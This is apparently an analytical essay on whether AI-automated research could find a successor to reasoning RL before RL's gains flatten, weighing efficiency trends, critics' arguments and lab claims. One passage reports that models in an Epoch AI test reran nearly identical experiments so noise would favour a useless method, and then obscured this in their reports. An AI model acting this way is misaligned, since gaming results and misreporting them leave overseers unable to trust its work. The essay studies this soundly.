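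In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, Dean Ball, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, separated two outcomes that people making this argument tend to merge: automated research might make AI improve faster within the present paradigm, or it might change the nature of AI itself. He imagined a laboratory with 1,000 research staff, 800 looking for gains within the paradigm and 200 investigating new ones. Both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, so AI agents could multiply the output of both.

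The returns could still be very different. For the 800, they depend on how many efficiency gains people have missed, and for the 200, on the quality of the researchers' ideas, the number of directions left to explore, and how many of those need new data from the physical world. Ball's example is a robot that can do any manual job, which might require recordings of human perception that no automated researcher could collect. He found it hard to believe that automation would bring the 200 no meaningful gains, but he did not estimate their size.

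Ball thought that models often failed completely at producing interesting hypotheses and research agendas. He asked whether this mattered if a brilliant person could hand an idea to many automated junior researchers. This weakness matters less for the 800, whose goals are already clear. The 200 would still have to persuade managers to give their ideas compute. Ball described this persuasion as office politics and much harder to automate than coding.

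Automated research could affect the runway in three ways. Under his distinction, more efficient RL and AI-written training problems would both be progress within the paradigm, and they would lengthen the runway. The third, a successor paradigm, would replace the current one.

### A successor paradigm

Companies could start scaling a successor cheaply, as they did with reasoning RL. Of the three ways, only this one would make it irrelevant how much further RL can scale.

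AI 2027 describes a fairly concrete candidate for what comes next. Today's models reason by writing text and reading it back. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits from one step to the next. Inside the model, the same information is a list of several thousand numbers. In the scenario, automated researchers let the model pass that list directly back to its early layers, a technique called neuralese. This could transmit over 1,000 times more information per step, and the model could then reason for longer without putting every thought into words.

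Neuralese makes training slower. A model training on existing text can predict every word in a sentence at the same time, because it already has the words that come before each one. With neuralese, it has to finish each step before starting the next. The AI Futures Project guessed that this was why leading companies had not adopted the technique, and expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027. Researchers at Meta had published an implementation in 2024, so the automated researchers in the story succeed by making a known idea practical, which is easier than inventing one.

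There are few estimates of how often such breakthroughs come. A forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2027, as putting the chance at "maybe like 8%/yr". He meant a breakthrough, such as neuralese, that would lead to superhuman AI coders within a year or two. At that rate, the chance of at least one in three years is about 22%. If automation made research four times as fast and the rate of breakthroughs rose in proportion, the chance would be about 63%. Both figures are as rough as the original guess, and a more modest successor would be more likely than the kind he described. The 63% figure also assumes that breakthroughs come in proportion to research effort, which many critics of the argument deny.

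### More efficient reinforcement learning

Efficiency gains are easier to quantify because people have been measuring them for years. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimated the trend at about half an order of magnitude, or roughly 3x, a year. Better rules for balancing model size against data gave a gain of at least 3x, and a collection of small changes to the original transformer gave about 6x, at least in small models. He estimated a total gain of 10 to 100x from GPT-2 to GPT-4. According to Ball, Dario Amodei has put the gains at a single laboratory at about 4x a year. An illustration in AI 2027 is more cautious, with the cost of training a model of GPT-4's ability halving each year.

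A reasonable test is how long such gains would take to offset the 10,000-fold increase in RL compute that Ord calculated for raising a model's AIME score from 20% to 80%. If efficiency triples every year, the gain after t years is 3ᵗ, which reaches 10,000 when t = 4 / log₁₀ 3, or about 8.4 years. At 6x a year, it takes 5.1 years. The last column of the table is for the case where AI systems speed up research so that each year brings four years' worth of discoveries.

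| Efficiency gain per year | Years to gain 10,000x at the present pace | Years if research runs four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 3x | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 4x | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 6x | 5.1 | 1.3 |

The 6x rate is optimistic for training. It is towards the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate for a different quantity, how much the cost of running a model of a given capability falls each year.

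Developers would keep buying chips as well as improving efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the 10,000x increase takes 3.7 years without automation. Making research four times as fast cuts that to about 1.6 years. Automation then saves about two years, compared with more than six when efficiency is the only source of growth.

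Between o1 and o3, RL compute was growing about 1,000x a year. Once it can grow only fourfold a year, efficiency has to improve about 250-fold a year to make up the difference. If efficiency normally improves 4x a year, Amodei's figure, research would have to run four times as fast, since four years of progress at that rate multiply to 256x. At 3x a year, it would have to run about five times as fast. The true requirement may be lower, because the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the same pace after RL's fastest growth should have ended. Aschenbrenner expected a speedup of 3x or more once AI could do over 90% of a researcher's work, and 10x or more at full automation. A fourfold speedup would therefore probably require nearly full automation.

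All of these figures assume that progress scales with the speed of research. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its analysis. METR could not rule out a substantial acceleration, but it also listed reasons why one might not last, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments.

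Ball's scenarios show how much depends on this assumption. He started from Amodei's 4x a year and considered cases in which automated researchers multiply that gain by 10, 2 or 1.2. The gain would then be 40x, 8x or 4.8x a year, and the 10,000x would take 2.5, 4.4 or 5.9 years, against 6.6 at the present rate. He thought the 40x case unlikely, but even that is far more cautious than a literal tenfold speedup. If research ran ten times as fast and progress kept pace, a year would bring ten successive 4x gains, or about a millionfold improvement, and the 10,000x would take eight months.

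Diminishing returns are one reason for caution, since developers find the easiest improvements first. Aschenbrenner replied that algorithms had improved about 100-fold in four years, or half an order of magnitude a year, while the research staff at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. If that ratio held, each round of progress would supply more automated research effort than the next round required. His comparison leaves out the growth in experiment compute over that period, which may have caused some of the progress he credits to people.

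AI 2027 treats the limits as closer. In its illustration, AI systems that speed up research a hundredfold halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every 3.65 days, but only five to ten times before progress levels off. The total gain is between 32x and about 1,000x, well short of 10,000x. Faster research would bring these gains sooner but would not increase the total. This is only an example, but it shows that large gains require both faster research and many improvements left to find.

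Research may bring better returns in RL than in pretraining, where most of these estimates come from, partly because RL is newer. Khatri and colleagues found that a better recipe doubled the slope, which would cut Ord's 10,000x to 100x. Ordinary efficiency gains of 3x a year would take more than four years to save as much. Automated researchers looking for steeper slopes could lengthen the runway faster than the table suggests.

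Automated researchers might miss some improvements if they can run only small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model refers back to earlier text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, so its benefits were not obvious. It became crucial as models grew. Other improvements, including the rescaling method that Aschenbrenner mentioned, help at every size, so automated researchers would find them much more reliably through small experiments.

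### Problems and training environments written by AI

AI systems could also relieve the shortage of problems at the right level of difficulty. For example, one copy of a model can write a short program, and another can try to work out its output by reasoning alone. Running the program gives the correct answer, so no person has to check the work. The system attempts each problem several times and discards those it always or never solves. As the model improves, it writes harder programs, so the supply of suitable problems grows instead of shrinking.

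In 2025, several research groups worked on models that improve on tasks they set themselves and can get better at setting them. Weston and Foerster list *Absolute Zero* and *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* among these projects. They report that some forms of self-improvement, including models writing their own training data, have already brought sizeable gains. Synthetic data and AI judges are now standard parts of building leading models. But Weston and Foerster describe AI that redesigns its own architecture as in its infancy. The evidence is therefore strongest for self-generated training data, which would do least to replace the runway.

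A model can also learn from worked examples written by a stronger one, as Phi-4-reasoning did, but a company with the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. Iterated distillation and amplification, the second breakthrough in AI 2027, is a way around this. The developer first uses far more compute than usual on each problem, perhaps by letting the model think longer or running many copies and keeping the best answers. It then trains the model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the improved model. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, learned this way by playing against itself.

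Early versions of the method have worked for years in fields such as Go, mathematics and code because a program can check the results. The scenario assumes that by 2027 models can also judge less clear-cut work, such as a research plan. RL could then expand into fields where good problems are now scarce, but training will amplify even small errors in the models' judgment. For example, a judge that prefers confident answers would teach the model to sound confident. Weston and Foerster list three open problems: whether such judgments are reliable, whether AI-written tasks are correct and varied enough, and whether skills learned on them carry over to real tasks.

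Even an unlimited supply of good problems would not by itself reduce the compute that RL needs. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses three huge data centres to produce synthetic data and two to update the model with it, while also paying people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. AI-written problems would remove the risk that gains from RL level off early for lack of training material. But they would not change Ord's calculation unless the model also learned more from each attempt.

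### Proposals that laboratories already have

Alexander makes another argument, separate from his estimate of how often large discoveries arrive, that would make the runway nearly irrelevant even without automation. He thinks leading laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms "lying around" but will not risk pursuing them while scaling language models still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals, after which scaling will continue from where it left off. He mentions AI researchers only in an aside, saying they will make the field grow even faster.

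There is decent evidence that proposals for new approaches exist, and neuralese is one. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Transformer describes researchers who are pursuing others. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to build systems that predict a compressed, abstract version of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels. A robot using a model of this kind, Meta's V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects it had not seen before. The result is real, but it is far from showing that the approach could replace a language model in mathematics or programming.

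Evidence for "a few months" is much weaker. If laboratories avoid proposals for as long as scaling works, as Alexander says, they will know little about how those proposals behave at large scale when they need them. Neuralese may be unused because it is inefficient, and a slowdown in RL would not by itself fix that. Alexander may also be wrong that companies wait. Ball says some researchers at the laboratories investigate new paradigms, and Aschenbrenner reported rumours in 2024 that all the laboratories were making large bets on ways around the data wall before pretraining had stalled. Companies that begin early are more likely to have something ready.

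Automation would make Alexander's claim more plausible. Sorting through existing proposals takes less research taste than inventing new ones, and current AI systems are better at running experiments than at choosing goals. A laboratory could assign thousands of agents to its backlog of ideas and test many at small scale in the time a human team would need for a few. It would still have to decide which of the promising ideas to test in a large training run.

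If he is right about the length of the gap, outsiders might never notice it. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a complete halt of three months would leave it about 3.5 points behind. A new record-holder could fall that far below Epoch AI's trend line without looking unusual.

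## The case that new paradigms do not come from more research labor

Once AI agents had worked through the proposals that laboratories already have, they would need to produce new ideas. The argument then depends on the assumption that a field with more researchers finds its next paradigm sooner. Critics doubt this, based on the history of science and on how AI systems learn. Most of their reasons would apply even if every agent had as much computing power as it could use.

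### Ideas get harder to find

Economists often describe progress as the product of two quantities:

growth = number of researchers × research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tracked research effort and research productivity, meaning how much growth each researcher adds, across industries, products and firms. They found that effort was rising substantially while productivity fell sharply. One of their examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so productivity halved about every 11 years over roughly 45 years.

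But the doubling continued, because companies hired enough people to make up for the decline. People who expect automated research to work think AI could do the same on a much larger scale. Density doubled every two years, or about 22 times in 45 years, so each doubling raised the number of researchers needed for the next by about 14%. Suppose the industry had then multiplied its staff by 18 once and never hired again. If output rises in proportion to staff, the next 22 doublings would take roughly 15 years instead of 45. By the end, the pace would have fallen back to one doubling every two years. A single large increase in labor therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, and the workforce has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

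AI research appears to be a harder case than chips. By Aschenbrenner's figures, algorithmic efficiency rose 100-fold while a leading laboratory's staff grew tenfold, so each doubling raised the staff needed for the next by about 41%. The true figure may be higher, because he left out the growth in compute. Still, on his figures, a thousandfold increase in labor would keep progress faster than today's until algorithms had improved a millionfold, if that much improvement is possible. So for efficiency gains, the reply to Bloom and colleagues is fairly strong, and the history of chips supports it.

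That history is much weaker evidence about successor paradigms. Chip density and training efficiency both rose through many improvements towards a known goal, so researchers can measure how much each new person contributes. AI has had only a handful of paradigm shifts, and people disagree about which developments to count, so nobody can calculate how much more labor each one took than the last.

Critics sometimes cite evidence of a broader decline in discovery. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, has twice quoted Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that understanding intelligence gets harder as science advances. Allen noted that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a crude measure of discovery, and Lambert granted that the example might be extreme.

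### Crowded fields favor established work

Even if more researchers have more good ideas, a crowded field may fail to take them up. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They divided the papers into 241 subjects and compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

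One of Chu and Evans's measures is a disruption score. A paper scores above zero if later work tends to cite it without citing the older papers it drew on, which suggests that it has replaced them. It scores below zero if later work tends to cite both. The first two rows of the table give the shares they estimated from trends across subjects. The last row is the second row multiplied by the number of papers.

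| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share that rank among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number that rank among the most disruptive 5% | 88 | 360 | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers gets about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, and the second tenfold increase in papers multiplies the number of disruptive ones by only 1.7. More work still produces more new directions, but with steeply diminishing returns.

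Established papers also become harder to displace as a field grows. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next, with a correlation of 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers went from receiving 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year to 16.7% when it published 100,000.

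Chu and Evans think limited attention explains both patterns. Reviewers and readers with too much to read judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know. Authors therefore present their work as an extension of famous papers and avoid ideas that fit badly with them. New ideas also compete. Chu and Evans compare this to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with each other and none spreads far.

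The data cannot prove that a field's size slows its progress. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* reports an effect of size beyond the effect of time, but could not rule out that young fields try many directions, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. Citations can also give a misleading picture of progress. The most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, even though the field has continued to advance.

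The pattern may be weaker in machine learning. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for breakthroughs that a small laboratory can easily check, and gives deep learning as an example. If a new training method clearly works, other groups can confirm this by running it, whatever its standing in the literature.

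Some of the causes that Chu and Evans propose would not affect AI researchers. An AI system does not need tenure, and it can read far more papers than a person. A company could also order a thousand agents to ignore the standard approach, which no university could ask of its staff. This reply is reasonable but rests more on argument than evidence. Agents learn to do research from the existing literature, so they may favor the same ideas even with no careers to protect. Some attention would also remain scarce, because managers or their automated replacements would still have to decide which ideas to develop.

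Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University applied the study to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They suggested that AI research may have become stuck in this way, since the transformer has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. They left open whether research done by AI could help find a new paradigm, but they thought a gradual increase in AI's role was more likely than a sudden moment when AI begins to improve itself.

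### New paradigms often lack a score

Reasoning RL rewards a model for answers that a program can check, so models improve most at work that resembles this training. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 response to AI 2027, Lambert applied this to AI research. He expected AI systems to work by rapid trial and error on narrow signals, such as a benchmark score or the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He thought such improvements were crucial for making a model a bit better, but that a different kind of idea had led people to train GPT-3 or to scale up RL for o1.

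A new approach can also look worse than the old one at first. Suppose an established method scores 60 at the size of a typical experiment and gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while a new method scores 40 but gains 12. The new method pulls ahead only at roughly 700 times the compute of the experiment. An automated search that keeps whatever scores highest in small experiments would discard it.

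The history of neural networks is broadly similar. Transformer recounts how the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. By 1971, most of the field had turned to programs that followed hand-written rules. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025) that researchers in the 1990s had some good ideas but could produce only very small demonstrations, which convinced no one.

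Sutskever's account of research taste helps explain how people keep going at such times. When an experiment fails, either the idea is wrong or the code has a bug, and researchers often can't tell which from the result alone. He relies on what he calls a top-down belief that something like this has to work, which he bases on simplicity, beauty and analogy with the brain. Because of this belief, he keeps looking for the bug when a system that only follows its scores would drop the idea. But the same stubbornness keeps other people working on bad ideas for years, and successful researchers are the ones whose stories get told.

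Lambert's later Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), adds that even ordinary model-building has many goals at once. A lower loss does not reliably mean a more useful model. In training after pretraining, he says, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse elsewhere. The best researchers make many ideas work together, while AI agents in early tests mostly have to improve a single number. He recalls that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

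Some paradigms do improve scores on existing tests, though. Reasoning RL raised results on AIME, for example, so a search guided by benchmarks could in principle have noticed it. The search could also test each method at several sizes and rank it by how fast it improves with size, which would have kept the new method in the example above. This would help with methods that compete on existing tests, but much less with a method whose main benefit is an ability that no one has thought to measure.

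Research taste may be trainable, though the direct evidence, Anthropic's test of how well Claude models choose the next step in an investigation, is modest. Sutskever offers a reason to expect more. Basic RL rewards a model only at the end of a task, which makes long projects slow to learn from. A value function, which estimates partway through whether things are going well, could teach a model that a direction was unpromising long before the project finished. When Patel mentioned doubts about whether models can learn such estimates, Sutskever said he fully expected people to use value functions. He has not shown that they work for research, where it may take years to learn whether a direction was good.

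A reader's comment on *State of play of AI progress* makes a more basic objection. In AI 2027, research speeds up 25 times only once AI systems beat people at the whole job, including finding new paradigms, so showing that today's systems optimize narrow scores does not refute the scenario. The disagreement is about how long it takes to get from AI that does all the coding to AI that does all the research.

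AI 2027 estimates that this step would take people about five years without AI help. It would take one year if AI coders make research five times as fast, as the scenario assumes, or 20 months at the commenter's guess of three times. If Lambert's doubts mean that the step needs 20 years of human work, it would take four to seven years at those speeds, long enough for a slowdown in reasoning RL to matter a great deal. Neither side has good evidence for its number.

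### Adding more agents

Lambert also doubts that large numbers of agents will help as much as people expect. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can run in parallel and N workers divide that share equally, the whole job goes faster by this factor:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

The part that cannot run in parallel sets a ceiling of 1 / (1 − p), however many workers there are.

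| Share of work that can run in parallel | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 99 times |

In the first row, going from 100 agents to 10,000 adds almost nothing. Lambert thinks the remaining part of AI research is the judgment of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. He describes a researcher who gains a lot from running three or four agents. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy each day, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks.

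Amdahl's law is sound, but the limit it gives depends on the share of the work that can't be done in parallel, which nobody has measured for AI research. That share can also change. If AI systems learn to set good tasks, the supervisor is no longer the limit, and the maximum speedup rises. Lambert expects the agents to run into the same problem, since dividing a problem among thousands of workers is hard for anyone, but his essay gives no data on how well groups of agents coordinate.

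His stronger point is that copies of a model tend to produce similar ideas. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of proposing a certain idea, at least one of 10,000 copies working independently is almost certain to propose it. If the chance per copy is one in a billion, the chance that any of them proposes it is about 1 in 100,000. Adding copies therefore works well for ideas the model is fairly likely to have, and a new paradigm may not be one of them.

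When Patel asked Sutskever what a million copies of him could achieve, Sutskever said he did not know but expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. He attributed the similarity between today's models to pretraining, since companies use much the same data, though RL already produces some differences. As a remedy, he suggested letting agents see what the others are working on and rewarding them for doing well, so that some would look for a different approach to stand out. Nobody yet knows whether such competition would produce useful new research ideas or only superficial variety.

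Lambert's third source of friction is organizational. People at the top of a company decide who gets resources, and he does not expect that to change. He considers this a small drag in itself.

Lambert expects AI to automate engineering and basic model research, including some choices about a model's design, and he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step forward. But he sees no simple route from there to models that find the next paradigm, and he worries that faster optimization will not bring one. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he mainly argues against an intelligence explosion and predicts roughly linear progress. That could still be fast enough to hide a flattening in reasoning RL, so a person could accept most of his essay and also believe that how much reasoning RL can still improve matters less than it seems.

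### Researchers who want a different approach

Some prominent researchers go further and argue that the present approach lacks something essential. Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research. In his view, scaling had drawn every company into the same work, leaving more companies than ideas. He thought current methods would make some further progress and then stall, and he said that they mainly lack the ability to generalize. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but would probably have a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

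Sutskever soon qualified this. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. The Epoch Capabilities Index has continued to rise since then, which fits his qualified claim. He also guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

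He said little about automation and did not claim that AI systems could not find the missing idea. He complained that companies had fixed on self-improving AI for want of other ideas, and he would rather they built AI that cares about sentient life, but that is a view about what companies should build. One of his examples supports the other side. The original transformer experiments each used at most 64 chips, and he concludes that showing a major idea works may take little compute. If the field lacks good ideas, AI systems that could supply them would be extremely valuable.

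Yann LeCun takes a similar position. Before leaving Meta, he said that the field would not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), according to Transformer. That leaves open whether a language model that cannot reach human level could still help researchers find its replacement. Sutskever and LeCun also have a stake, since each has founded a company to pursue an alternative. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, and LeCun's AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion.

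Yuan Cao, a former Google DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, argues that language models can recombine what they have learned but cannot invent truly new concepts by themselves, because their design and parameters stay fixed after training. If he is right, this is the most damaging objection to the case for automated discovery. He wants to combine language models with programs that manipulate explicit concepts. His company's early demonstration was a design for a strong, light and flexible sheet with overlapping scales, modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writers gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing work on such structures for decades, so the exercise shows little about whether either system can invent something new.

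World models, one of the proposed alternatives, may be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of ideas. They learn to predict how an environment will change, and they need far more data than they now have, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks. Startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Automated researchers could design a better world model, but people will still have to record the video until robots can.

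## Whether automated research can arrive before the gains flatten

Suppose the critics are wrong, and AI systems that take over research can find a successor to reasoning RL. They still have to find it in time. Progress keeps its pace only if this holds:

date of automation + time to find a successor + time to scale it ≤ date of flattening

If the left side falls later than the right, the slowdown lasts for the time between them. Shortening the condition to "automation comes before flattening" leaves out two of the terms. The table shows two cases with invented dates. Only the date of flattening differs between them.

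| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over research | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| They find a successor (6 months) | July 2028 | July 2028 |
| Developers finish scaling it (6 months) | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| Gains from reasoning RL flatten | July 2029 | April 2028 |
| Result | 6 months to spare | 9-month slowdown |

In Case B, automation arrives three months before flattening, and progress slows anyway. If the Epoch Capabilities Index then rose by 6 points a year, the rate for older non-reasoning models, instead of 14, it would gain 4.5 points over the nine months instead of 10.5. The forecast dates for all later levels of capability would move back by about five months.

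The six months for scaling are plausible, since OpenAI multiplied RL compute by ten in the four months between o1 and o3. The time to find a successor is much harder to estimate, because the only recent precedent is the development of reasoning RL. The search could begin before full automation. Ball thinks automated research probably won't arrive as one recognizable event, and people and partly automated teams can look for a successor in the meantime. If they finished half of the search in Case B by January 2028, the slowdown would last six months instead of nine.

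Even someone who considers Case A the most likely outcome should not be very confident of it. If the date when the successor is ready has a standard deviation of 18 months, the date of flattening has one of 16 months, and the two are independent, then the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 24 months. In that case, expecting the successor six months before the flattening gives only about a 60% chance of avoiding a slowdown. But the two dates are probably not independent.

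### Automation depends on reasoning RL

An automated researcher has to write and debug long programs, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and keep working towards a goal for days. Reasoning RL appears to be a main source of these skills. DeepSeek's model, for example, began to check and revise its own working during RL. If the gains from RL flatten early, models will improve more slowly and automated research will come later.

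A simple model gives a rough estimate of the delay. It assumes that AI systems can take over research once they score 21 points above today's best model on the Epoch index. That threshold is invented, and the index was not designed to measure research ability. At 14 points a year, models reach the threshold in 18 months. If RL flattens before then, they gain the remaining points at 6 a year. As in the two cases above, finding and scaling a successor to RL takes another 12 months.

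| RL flattens after | Automation arrives after | Successor ready after | Length of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 18 months | 30 months | none |
| 18 months | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 26 months | 38 months | 26 months |
| 6 months | 34 months | 46 months | 40 months |

If gains flatten before month 18, each month earlier that they flatten delays automation by about 1.3 months. If automation arrived after 18 months regardless of when gains flattened, the slowdown in the last row would take 24 months instead of 40.

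The table also shows that extending the runway beyond 30 months changes nothing, because the successor is ready before the runway ends. Between 18 and 30 months, the length of the runway affects only how long the slowdown lasts. Below 18 months, it also determines when automation arrives. The claim that the runway is irrelevant therefore depends on the runway being fairly long.

The model probably overstates the delay, because the rate of 6 points a year comes from a period when AI did little to help researchers. At 10 points a year, flattening after 6 months would delay automation by about 5 months instead of 16. If the missing skill is research taste, and RL on checkable problems does little to teach it, early flattening would also delay automated research less than the table suggests, but a longer period of RL gains would not bring it any sooner either.

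Other shortages could delay both automated research and the flattening of RL gains. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June 2026 scenario in which the trend stalls includes limits on energy and chips as a possible cause. A chip shortage would slow the growth of RL runs, which would delay the flattening, but it would also leave fewer chips to run automated researchers.

### Whether existing models could be enough

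One reply is that automating AI research may not require better RL. After the gains flatten, laboratories can still give their best models better tools or let them work longer on each task.

The case for longer work is fairly strong on cost. Ord estimates that about three times as much inference compute gives the same gain as ten times as much RL compute. If RL stopped a factor of 100 in compute short of what automated research needed, a laboratory could make up the difference with about ten times as much inference. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its own staff use AI agents, reports that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Ten times the median is about $6,000 a day, which OpenAI's heaviest users already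 exceed. Ord worried that every customer would have to pay for the extra inference, but a laboratory that uses it only for its own research avoids that problem.

The estimate may not apply to research, however. Ord's exchange rate comes mainly from scores on mathematics problems, which the model can often solve by working longer. Extra time helps much less if the model would almost never propose the right idea, and nobody has measured the exchange rate for research taste.

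Better tools are already making a difference. OpenAI found that agents' success rate on its researchers' tasks rose between January and July 2026, at several levels of difficulty. It also says agents are especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, which removes a real obstacle. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. But OpenAI changed its models as well as its tools over those months, so we can't tell from these results how far better tools alone would take a fixed model.

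A direct test of existing models gave evidence against the reply. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI experiment. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training method for use after pretraining that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

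Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, apparently by copying older methods. But it made training much slower, and when the researchers compared scores after similar training times, the legitimate part of its gain was 15%. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their reports obscured this.

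The researchers then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best because it partly reconstructed the method from memory, but it still fell short of the published result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore struggled both to find a new idea and to implement a known one.

This evidence comes from one task with one paper for comparison, and Owen and Bye say that recent models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. But SDPO is an improvement within the current paradigm, and discovering a new paradigm is presumably harder. On this evidence, the models of autumn 2026 would not be enough, even with a fair amount of compute. If RL flattened now, more inference and better tools could plausibly shorten the delay in automation, but they would be unlikely to remove it.

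### How far automation has come

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published claims about the use of AI in their own research. Each claim concerns a different activity and relies on the company's own measurements.

Anthropic's index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution alone. The 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026 is the share of its research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none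 of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

The timing condition is about AL5, or something very close to it, so the 26% measures progress on an earlier step, which could be complete long before the last one begins. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work kept growing as they did from February to August, it would lead 90% of Anthropic's research by about February 2027, but people could still be choosing every project.

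There are also reasons to be cautious about the 26% figure. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records from July, including chat messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across companies. The models in Owen and Bye's test exaggerated their own results. Claude was rating records of other work, which should reduce this problem, but outsiders can't check its ratings.

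The share of tasks that AI leads is also different from the speedup, which depends heavily on the work that AI does not yet lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but the company does not yet believe the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

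METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which suggests that the speedup may have grown by November, although METR was judging the company's overall progress. Even a doubling would be well short of the fourfold speedup needed for efficiency gains alone to make up for the loss of RL's fastest growth.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached a milestone it calls an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Information had reported in autumn 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected the intern by that month and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028.

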